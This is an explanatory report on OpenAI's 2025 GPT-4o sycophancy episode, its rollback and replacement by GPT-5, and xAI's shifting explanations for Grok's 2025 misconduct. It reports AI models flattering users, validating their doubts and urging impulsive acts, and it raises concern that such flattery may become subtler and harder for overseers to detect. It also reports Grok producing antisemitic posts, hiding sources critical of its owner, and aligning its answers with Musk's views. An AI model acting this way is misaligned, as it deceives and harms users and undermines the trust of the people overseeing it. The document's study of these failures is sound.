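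OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The employees' account is hard to reconcile with the post of 2 May, in which OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers had worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never raised it as a formal objection. OpenAI deserves more blame if it overruled people who had correctly identified the problem than if it overruled a vague feeling. The employees spoke anonymously, and the article quotes no reply from OpenAI about the Slack channel.

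The investigation also gave more detail about the "positive signals" from users. By April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure. Critics had suspected something similar at the time. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) relayed the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's accusation that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". The employees' accounts partly support him. They suggest that return visits counted in favour of HH, but not that anyone at OpenAI chose flattery to increase them.

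Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the reporters that the company was building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". She said it paid attention to whether people returned because that showed the product was "useful enough to come back to". But people also return to things that flatter them, so it is impossible to tell from the number of return visits alone whether people came back for usefulness or flattery.

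Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who authorised the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify Turley as the executive overseeing the update, but they don't say who made the final decision. OpenAI wrote only that "we" had decided, which at least avoided making a scapegoat of one employee.

Georgetown Law's brief also put the release in the context of a longer decline in safety work. OpenAI had dissolved its "superalignment" safety team in May 2024, and the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. OpenAI discussed neither in its two posts. These cuts may have made OpenAI more likely to miss a warning, but the brief does not directly connect them to the lack of a sycophancy test.

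### What the rollback restored

OpenAI went back to the version released on 27 March, which employees called GG. The flattery had probably begun before the April update, so going back to GG could not remove all of it. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates included the March one. The person who found GPT-4o "yes-man like lately" wrote on the day the April rollout finished, so that complaint probably also covered earlier behaviour.

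Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders had already received a stream of puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to the "new behaviour". GG came out near the end of that month, so some of the emails may have concerned an even earlier version.

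According to the same investigation, OpenAI rolled back no further than GG because GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and the company did not want to lose those gains. It had therefore accepted some flattery to keep a more capable model. On 29 April it told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". That was probably true compared with HH, but a reader could easily have thought it meant the problem was over.

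OpenAI used the name "GPT-4o" before the update, while it was live and after the rollback, and had made five major updates under that name since May 2024. People who say that GPT-4o was sycophantic may therefore mean the version that lasted a few days or the earlier one that OpenAI restored.

Several specialists doubted from the start that a rollback could be enough. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take "more substantial changes to how models are developed and trained". Adler, in the same article, warned that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of AI, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o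 was so bad at it, and that later systems would flatter more skilfully. If they are right, users' complaints are a poor measure of success, because complaints would also stop if the flattery became subtle.

The rollback could not undo conversations that had already taken place. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law asked how the company had notified the people who received such replies. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT.

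### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised a number of changes in the two posts. Its later documents and some reporting allow a partial check:

- Testing for sycophancy before a release. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, includes sycophancy scores.
- Broader offline evaluations. On 2 May OpenAI had said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an update of October 2025, includes a new set of tests for it.
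- Blocking a release over bad behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Outsiders rarely hear about a release that did not happen. In June 2025 OpenAI did roll back a version of another model, o4-mini, within a week, after automated monitoring detected more flagged content. It did not wait for a public outcry that time, but the version had still reached users.
- An opt-in "alpha" phase for volunteers, in some cases. The release notes up to August 2026 mention none, though OpenAI may have run one without listing it there.
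- Announcing even subtle updates, with their known limitations. OpenAI listed limitations for two releases in June 2025, and for one of them, a voice update, it warned of stray sounds resembling advertisements. When it adjusted the tone of its models in February, March and May 2026, it announced each change but described only improvements.
- A choice of personalities. Users had one by late 2025, with options such as "candid" and "friendly".

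The sycophancy test is the best documented of these. On a scale where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and a slower GPT-5 version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, OpenAI found that the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

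OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, the kind of change to training that Koyejo had called for. Using the score this way makes the results a little harder to interpret, because a model can learn to produce whatever earns a high score, as GPT-4o had learned to please its users. The measurement on real traffic is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI did that scoring too. Georgetown Law had complained a week earlier that the company had arranged no independent check of its fixes, and OpenAI's own figures did not resolve that complaint.

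The GPT-4o in this comparison was the version people were using in the summer of 2025, months after OpenAI had removed the April update and changed the system prompt. By OpenAI's own measure, it was still nearly three times as sycophantic as its successor. OpenAI gave no score for the April version, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the rollback removed.

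## GPT-5 as the replacement for GPT-4o, and the users who objected

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It said GPT-5 was less inclined to flatter, among many other improvements. A vocal group of users objected, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, who kept it until February 2026. The protesters mainly blamed the company for removing the model. Some critics, including an OpenAI employee, thought GPT-4o itself was the problem.

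### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-5

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), is mostly about coding, writing, health and general intelligence, but a short passage deals with sycophancy. In it, OpenAI mentioned the April update to GPT-4o and wrote that it had since built new tests for flattery and trained GPT-5 on examples that would normally make a model agree too readily. It reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to draw out flattery had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent.

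These are evidently the offline scores from the GPT-5 system card. They describe how the models behaved when a prompt invited flattery, so they don't mean that GPT-4o flattered people in one of every seven ordinary replies. OpenAI also ran its own test on real traffic, which was closer to everyday use, but published only the relative fall. The 75 per cent drop for paying users could be from 40 replies in a thousand to 10, or from 4 to 1.

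OpenAI reported that the main GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though its researchers judged the sexual content to be of low severity.

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it was still developing its tests for emotional dependency and mental distress, which were hard to measure partly because such cases seemed rare. Less than three weeks later, on 26 August, it wrote more confidently that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4o in avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

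On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It said this had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. The safety tests it published with this claim compared the GPT-5 of 15 August with the October version, so they don't show how GPT-4o performed. But if two months' work could remove most of the August model's poor replies to people in distress, GPT-5 was at best a partial remedy when OpenAI first moved everyone to it.

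### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI (2026) explained why it had brought GPT-4o back in the same post in which it announced the final retirement. Together with the launch post and Wu's timeline, it gives this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 | GPT-5 was its "best AI system yet" |
| Within days | Returned GPT-4o to paying subscribers | Some needed more time to move their work, and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth |
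| September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in mid-conversation, whichever one the user had chosen | The conversation had turned to a sensitive or emotional topic |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced GPT-4o's retirement | Newer models had improved in personality and creative work, and only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | As announced |

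OpenAI did not give safety as the reason for either the removal or the retirement. In August it also replaced four other models, including o3 and GPT-4.5, which suggests that it was mainly simplifying the product. In the January post it did not mention sycophancy. It wrote that GPT-4o's admirers had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that these later versions were now good enough to replace it.

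The figure of 0.1 per cent is hard to interpret because free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August, and OpenAI did not say whether it had counted them. Even 0.1 per cent would be 100,000 people for every 100 million using ChatGPT in a day.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was switching some conversations away from GPT-4o, including some that the model's fans valued most. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said emotional conversations might move to GPT-5 or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI was therefore selling access to GPT-4o while keeping it out of some conversations where a bad reply could do the most damage. The company presumably thought GPT-4o handled these conversations worse, though it never gave that as a reason for retiring the model.

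GPT-4o remained available in some forms after its retirement. Business customers could use it inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's help pages. Outside developers could still use older, fixed copies through the API, the interface that lets other software use OpenAI's models. But on 17 February OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that ChatGPT users had known, from the API. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*, which retells a report in Wired, says that fans found the remaining version a poor substitute. OpenAI was due to shut off the oldest copy, from May 2024, on 23 October 2026.

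### What users said they had lost

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers checked every post for ten themes. About 27 per cent of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work or creative projects, and 6 per cent did both. More than half fitted none of the themes.

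Many of the companions had names. One user wrote of a character called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another mourned Hugh, an "emotional support cryptid". For these users, changing the model meant losing the persona, even if ChatGPT kept the character's name and the facts it had stored about the user. Lai thinks this is why so few of them talked about moving to another company's chatbot. In Wu's later and much larger sample, only 2.3 per cent of posts were mainly about alternatives.

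People who used GPT-4o for work had a different complaint. A creative professional in Lai's sample called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of fiction. The user said that GPT-5 invented things twice in one session and then pretended to have read the story. GPT-5 made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own tests, but a model can improve on average and still get worse at one person's task.

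Some Japanese speakers grieved too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, cites a Japanese user who said the old model was like "a friend of my heart", had cried all morning and wanted to be able to choose it again.

Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style and the quality of its replies, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal alternative. A post could be counted under two reasons.

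Both samples consist of committed protesters. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample posted about ten times each on average, and people content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. The studies show what the protesters cared about but can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users agreed with them.

### Whom the protesters blamed

Wu also sorted the 27,560 posts that made a demand. In 46 per cent of them, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility. In 42 per cent they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in 21 per cent they objected to changes in its behaviour or to the switching of models. The order of the top two is uncertain because Wu has so far checked the coding only for the reasons, on 200 posts, and not for the demands. Still, the study is good evidence that many protesters wanted more than the return of GPT-4o.

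Neither Lai nor Wu counted how many people blamed GPT-5 itself. In some of the posts Lai quotes, users treated it as a person of bad character, and one accused it of "consistently deflecting blame". Another user asked people not to hate GPT-5, since "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." Others addressed Sam Altman by his first name and called the removal cruel. In these examples, people criticised GPT-5's manner and mistakes but accused OpenAI and Altman of wronging them.

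The way OpenAI removed the model seems to have made users angrier. OpenAI gave them no warning in August, and it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Lai found that posts about lost choice were more likely than other posts to mention rights, consent or fair treatment (27.7 per cent against 14.9 per cent). Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", the share was 52 per cent. Lai found no such pattern for expressions of grief.

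Lai concludes that the loss of choice was a key catalyst that turned private grievances into a collective protest. The numbers support a weaker claim, because they only show which words appear together, and someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already close to complaining about their rights.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it finally retired GPT-4o, but many users were still angry. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* quotes one who wrote, "OpenAI calls it ‘0.1% usage’. We call it betrayal". A petition to keep the model had gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to The Hans India, and Chinese fans wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank.

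### How they answered the charge of harm

Many protesters felt personally attacked when GPT-4o was called harmful. Of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand, 13 per cent objected to stigma, such as descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional. The argument was still going on in October 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes a supporter who insisted that the campaign was not stubbornness, delusion or illness.

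Other users replied that GPT-4o had helped them. One in Lai's sample said it had "saved me from anxiety and depression", and another, quoted in Mint, credited it with a "renewed will to live". A fair account of the model has to include what these people say about their own lives, but their experience doesn't settle whether GPT-4o was safe. A chatbot can comfort one lonely person and encourage another to stop taking medication, and the same readiness to agree may well produce both results.

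In October 2026 a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models under a suitable licence. The company could keep its training data and methods secret and would not have to go on running GPT-4o. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considered the model too outdated to keep but too valuable to give away. For anyone who thinks GPT-4o is dangerous, releasing the weights would be worse than leaving the model in ChatGPT, because OpenAI could not withdraw it or move an emotional conversation to a safer model once people were running it on their own computers.

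### The case against GPT-4o

On 6 November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that 4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". By "insufficiently aligned" he meant, roughly, that it did not behave in line with the goals it should have had. He blamed the model and did not mention OpenAI, which had trained GPT-4o, brought it back, and been selling access to it again for about three months. He later deleted the post, which Wu reproduces.

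Adam Newgas criticised OpenAI in *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He compared it to a cigarette manufacturer that had realised its product was addictive and harmful. He argued that OpenAI had reduced sycophancy and customers had demanded it back. In his view, the company could conclude either that sycophancy was terrifying and should be avoided, or that much of a model's popularity depended on it. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had botched the launch, leaving users with lower limits and stupider models.

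Some critics go further and treat the protest as a symptom of GPT-4o's effect on its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) mentions a researcher who warned that a model good at emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its withdrawal. This view has some merit, but it can turn every defence of GPT-4o into evidence against it. It also doesn't explain well why people who missed a working tool objected, some of whom could name specific tasks that GPT-5 did worse.

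OpenAI's own conduct is better evidence that it should have withdrawn GPT-4o sooner. On 7 August it published a test in which GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as its successor. Within days it was offering GPT-4o again, and it continued to for six months. The company could reply that adults may choose a chatbot they find warm, and that removing it suddenly can hurt people who depend on it. Keeman and Keeman cite research on Replika, a companion app, whose users felt loss and betrayal when an update abruptly changed its behaviour. Such harm is a reason to give people notice and help with the change, which OpenAI could have done in August, but a weak reason to keep a riskier model on sale until the following February.

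### Whether GPT-5 was a remedy

Keeman and Keeman tested the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on topics such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, five times on each of three models. A language model then scored the replies from 1 to 10. The table compares GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, the smallest GPT-5 model they tested.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
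|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or unqualified advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

Of the three differences, only the one in empathy was small enough to be due to chance. The gaps were larger in some conversations than on average. Early in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But in the conversations about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored only 7.64 for the safety of its advice, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. On these results, the newer model was better at noticing danger but too ready to advise people who needed a professional.

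Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. All the empathy scores were just below 9, so the scale may have been too coarse to detect a difference that users could feel. People also missed GPT-4o's humour and style, which an empathy score would not necessarily capture. The researchers ran their tests through the API with their own short system prompt, so the persona may have differed from the one in ChatGPT.

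The study tested GPT-5-mini, which also limits what it can show about the replacement. At launch, free users got that model only after they had reached their limit on GPT-5. The authors work for Keido Labs, not OpenAI, so the study is still an outside check on how the newer models treat people in distress. It did not measure sycophancy, so it can neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's figures on that.

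*GPT-5s Are Alive*, another LessWrong post, accepts that those figures show a large short-term improvement but, like critics after the April rollback, warns that the flattery may just become harder to spot.

GPT-5 also changed soon after OpenAI had published its scores. When users complained that it was cold, OpenAI made it warmer, with more phrases such as "good question" and "great start". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the company said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. But telling people that their questions are good is a mild form of the flattery OpenAI had just trained the model to drop. Later versions added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. By February 2026 some users had the opposite complaint. One user quoted in Mint called GPT-5.2 "so patronising" and said it tried to calm everything down. OpenAI had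 promised in January to work on "overly cautious or preachy responses".

A better model came too late for people whom GPT-4o had already harmed. OpenAI offered them nothing in the launch post or the retirement announcement. It described improvements for future conversations and sympathised only with users about to lose access. The protesters hardly raised the subject either. About 1 per cent of the posts with a demand in Wu's study, 311 in all, asked for compensation or a similar remedy, and Wu defined that category as covering losses from GPT-4o's removal or alteration, not harm from its flattery.

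## How xAI explained Grok's misconduct in 2025 and 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly misbehaved in public in 2025 and 2026. At first xAI mostly blamed instructions that someone had given the model, and later it blamed users. Musk sometimes blamed the model itself, and in July 2025 his explanations were hard to reconcile with xAI's.

Grok answers questions on its own website and replies publicly on X, formerly Twitter, when users tag it in a post. X became part of xAI in March 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Elon Musk's xAI sets AI benchmark records*, 2025). From then on, one company built the model, wrote its instructions and ran the site where it posted. xAI therefore had no outside supplier to blame, unlike Microsoft, which could have blamed OpenAI when Bing went wrong.

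### February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources

Less than a week after xAI released Grok 3, users noticed it leaving Musk and President Donald Trump out of its answers about who spread misinformation. MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) reports that users found the reason by turning on the "Think" setting, which displays the model's working notes. The notes referred to an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the behaviour once. By that Sunday morning Grok was mentioning Trump again, which suggested that the fault had been fixed.

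Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI had removed it once users complained. According to Fortune (2025), he also said that Musk had not been involved, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

The remark about culture put some of the blame on a rival company. But xAI had hired this person and let them change the instructions for every user without anyone else reviewing the change. xAI had also made a similar change before. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video documentary with a published transcript, recounts that two days earlier xAI had edited the system prompt to stop Grok from saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Suppressing claims about misinformation is harder to defend,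 but in both cases someone at xAI used the prompt to remove an embarrassing answer about the same two men.

Babuschkin thought critics were focusing too much on the employee. In a post he later deleted, which Willison reproduces, he wrote that xAI deliberately left its system prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asked Grok to do.

### May 2025: an "unauthorized modification"

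On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics such as baseball. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for the version of Grok that replies on X. The change was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI said it violated the company's policies and "core values".

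xAI said that whoever made the change had got around its review process, but, as Neowin (2025) points out, it did not say who that was. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* found that the statement mostly raised more questions. Many people suspected Musk, who had been saying that the subject deserved more attention. That is a reason for suspicion and no more, since nobody has produced evidence that he made or ordered the change. But "unauthorized" is a claim that only xAI could check, because only xAI knew who was allowed to edit the prompt.

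The company's explanation may also have been incomplete. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust in the same period, and that xAI had not clarified whether the change of 14 May was responsible. It isn't obvious why an instruction about South Africa would have led Grok to do this.

xAI's remedies were more substantial than in February. According to IT-Online, it began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and invited the public to comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. By promising these changes, xAI implicitly accepted that its procedures had been too weak.

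### July 2025: what Grok posted

On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were often responsible for hatred of white people. Users also got it to write violent sexual stories about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts goading it into recommending a second Holocaust.

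On Friday 4 July, before the posts, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over the weekend the company added new lines to the published prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported two of the lines on the morning of 8 July, before most of the scandal. Under them, Grok was to assume that some information from the media was biased, and was not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Many people therefore assumed that these lines had caused the posts, which was also Willison's first guess.

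xAI later blamed a different set of instructions. According to 80,000 Hours, an engineer's "unintended action" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July began feeding Grok an old, shelved version of its prompt. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m. the next day, a little over 16 hours later. By its own account the company had noticed the bad replies that morning, so if "morning" means Pacific time, it left Grok posting for at least three more hours. The monitoring team promised in May, if it existed by then, had not prevented this.

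### Five explanations within a week

Between them, xAI and Musk blamed nearly every layer of the chatbot:

| When | Who | What they blamed | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | xAI | Places where "training could be improved" | Model |
| 9 July | Musk | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Model and users |
| By 10 July | Musk | A "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok | System prompt and users |
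| 12 July | xAI | An update to a "code path upstream of the @grok bot" | Software around the model |
| After Grok's replies returned | Musk | Data "at the foundation model level" | Model's training data |

In a statement on 8 July, which CBS News quoted and xAI soon replaced, the company said it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts, and that X's millions of users helped it to "update the model where training could be improved". xAI evidently had not found the cause yet, but it at first treated the problem as partly a fault of the model.

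Musk's phrase "too compliant" can be read as admitting a defect in a model that xAI trained. But he added that Grok had been too eager to "be manipulated", and Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* took him to be accusing users. That accusation was partly right, because one user had invited an extreme answer by asking which historical figure could best deal with posts that seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods. In an earlier exchange, however, Grok had commented on the Jewish surname of the account that wrote such a post, although the post did not mention Jews. The Decoder also reports that some of the antisemitic comments appeared without clear prompting.

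xAI's longest explanation came on Saturday 12 July, with an apology for the "horrific behavior that many experienced". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the central claim that the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". Old code had made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones, and xAI had now removed the cause.

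xAI said it had found the harmful wording by running "ablations", experiments that take out one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three passages it identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in the thread.

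This diagnosis is more specific than the one OpenAI gave for the flattery of April 2025, and OpenAI reported no such experiments. It also explains the apparently unprompted posts better than Musk's talk of manipulation does, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread can make a bot hateful in a hateful thread even if nobody is trying to trick it.

Outsiders could not confirm xAI's explanation. Willison noted that the line about people who are politically correct had never appeared in the prompts xAI had published since May, so anyone relying on those prompts had been studying instructions that xAI did not blame. The company also added a filter, edited its published prompt and removed the old code within a few days, so, as with GPT-4o, outsiders could not tell which step had worked.

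### How instructions can change a model that stays the same

xAI's claim that the model was not at fault rests on a real distinction. On X, the model has to continue a text made up of the system prompt, the thread and the user's question. New instructions can therefore change every reply while the weights stay the same.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts editing a prompt with how Anthropic once made a version of Claude that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic found the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplified them. That took much more work than rewriting a few sentences, and it changed what happened inside the model.

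An instruction's effect also depends on context. "Reflect the tone of the post" produces an ugly answer when the post is ugly, but an engineer who tried the line only on ordinary questions might see nothing wrong with it.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. During training, a model learns which words, opinions and manners tend to go together, so an instruction meant to produce one of them can also produce others that its author didn't want. Goedecke, a blogger, suggests that models are prone to adopting well-known personalities because these appear so often in the training data. In a later post he cites as an example, Grok was asked whether Musk had visited Jeffrey Epstein's island and answered as if it were Musk, beginning "I did, but I never". Goedecke guesses that the prompt told Grok to respond to issues as Musk would. He hadn't seen such a line, but the mechanism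 he describes is plausible.

Two models can respond differently to the same words because they learned from different data, or because one had more training in refusing hateful requests. The following invented figures show what share of replies to hostile threads contain hate speech.

| | Current prompt | Old prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| Model B | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Suppose a company runs Model A and accidentally uses the old prompt. Its engineers keep the model but remove the prompt, see the rate of hate speech fall from 8.0 to 0.1 per cent, and blame the prompt. A critic keeps the prompt but replaces Model A with Model B, sees the rate fall from 8.0 to 0.3 per cent, and blames the model on equally good evidence. The hate speech depends on the weak model and the bad prompt together, and there's no sensible way to assign a share of it to each.

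Like the engineers in this example, xAI varied the instructions in its ablations but reported no test of the same instructions on another model. Its experiments can support the claim that certain lines set off the posts, but not that the model made no difference.

In a comment that Willison passed on, the programmer Ian Bicking argued that it was credulous to blame a prompt, because such a small change could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Even if the prompt had unlocked the behaviour, he argued, its ability to do so suggested that xAI took a looser approach to safety. He somewhat overstated the contrast, since people have also manipulated models with far more safety training than Grok, as 80,000 Hours points out. But his point about looser safety requires only that Grok was easier to manipulate than other models.

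### Whether the July accounts can be reconciled

Most of the explanations fit into a single chain of events. An engineer's mistake restored old instructions for Grok to match the tone of the posts around it, and on 8 July some of those posts came from neo-Nazis and people hoping for a scandal. Grok went along with them when it should have refused, and its training had left it prone to do that. On this reading, xAI described the beginning of the chain and Musk described the rest.

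The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is accurate only if it means that nobody had altered the weights. If xAI meant that the model's character had nothing to do with the outcome, Musk contradicted this when he called Grok too compliant and again when he blamed its data. Readers could easily take the second meaning, which was also more convenient for xAI. The company was by then selling other products built on its models, and customers would worry less about a fault in the code of one bot on X than about a fault in the models themselves.

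The two accounts imply different repairs. If old code was the whole problem, xAI had solved it by removing the code. Yet a few hours after Grok's replies returned, Musk said xAI was giving up on trying to fix the problem by improving the system prompt. He said several hours of work on the prompt had shown how hard it was to avoid "MechaHitler" without making Grok too left-wing for his taste. He promised that a future foundation model, the large general-purpose model that the chatbot runs on, would be better.

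Musk may have been talking about the broader difficulty of getting the politics he wanted out of Grok, not just the posts of 8 July. He had already criticized the training data in June, when he wrote that there was "far too much garbage" in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). He proposed having Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then training on the result. Because he held this opinion before the posts appeared, his July explanation is weak evidence about what caused them. It is better evidence that he didn't think changing Grok's instructions was enough.

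### Grok 4, launched the next day

xAI introduced Grok 4 in a livestream late on Wednesday 9 July, about a day after it had switched off Grok's replies. Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes a presentation built around benchmark scores, an advanced maths problem and an image of colliding black holes.

xAI did not present the model as a remedy for the antisemitic posts. Musk had been talking about a successor since June, and xAI had scheduled the launch before the scandal. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* places his "too compliant" remark in the livestream, which would have brought the two subjects together, but CBS News and TheWrap's *Elon Musk Blames X’s Antisemitic AI Meltdown on Grok* both quote it from a post on X. When Musk later said that a better foundation model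 would solve the problem, Grok 4 was already on sale, so he can't have thought that it had done so.

Press coverage still made the launch look like a break with the past. The Star's *Elon Musk says his new AI model 'better than PhD level'* (2025) attributed the praise of Hitler to "the Grok 3 chatbot", and Scientific American attributed it to previous versions of Grok. Both may be wrong. 80,000 Hours says there was decent evidence that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model into service over the weekend, and that this model wrote the posts. If so, users may have been talking to something close to Grok 4 before its launch. In any case, xAI blamed code outside the model, and the same code could have been used with Grok 4.

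xAI gave outsiders little help in judging whether the new model was safer. It released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. It published a safety report in August, after work with outside evaluators including the British government.

Within days, Grok 4 had problems too. When users asked its opinion on a controversial subject such as Israel and Palestine, it sometimes searched X for what Musk had said. When they asked its surname, it searched the web, found a meme about the scandal and answered "MechaHitler".

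On 15 July xAI explained both faults. It wrote that the model "reasons that as an AI it doesn't have an opinion", and then looks up what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. This time xAI attributed the fault to the model's own reasoning, but it still fixed it by changing the prompt, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs "of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Because xAI published the change, Willison could match the new lines to the faults, a kind of check that had been impossible a week earlier.

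### November 2025: praise for Musk

In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. Gizmodo's *Grok Would Still Choose Killing All Jews Over Destroying Elon Musk’s Brain* (2025) mentions that Grok told users Musk was smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk wrote on X that people had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to draw out a bad answer. He did not mention any fault at xAI.

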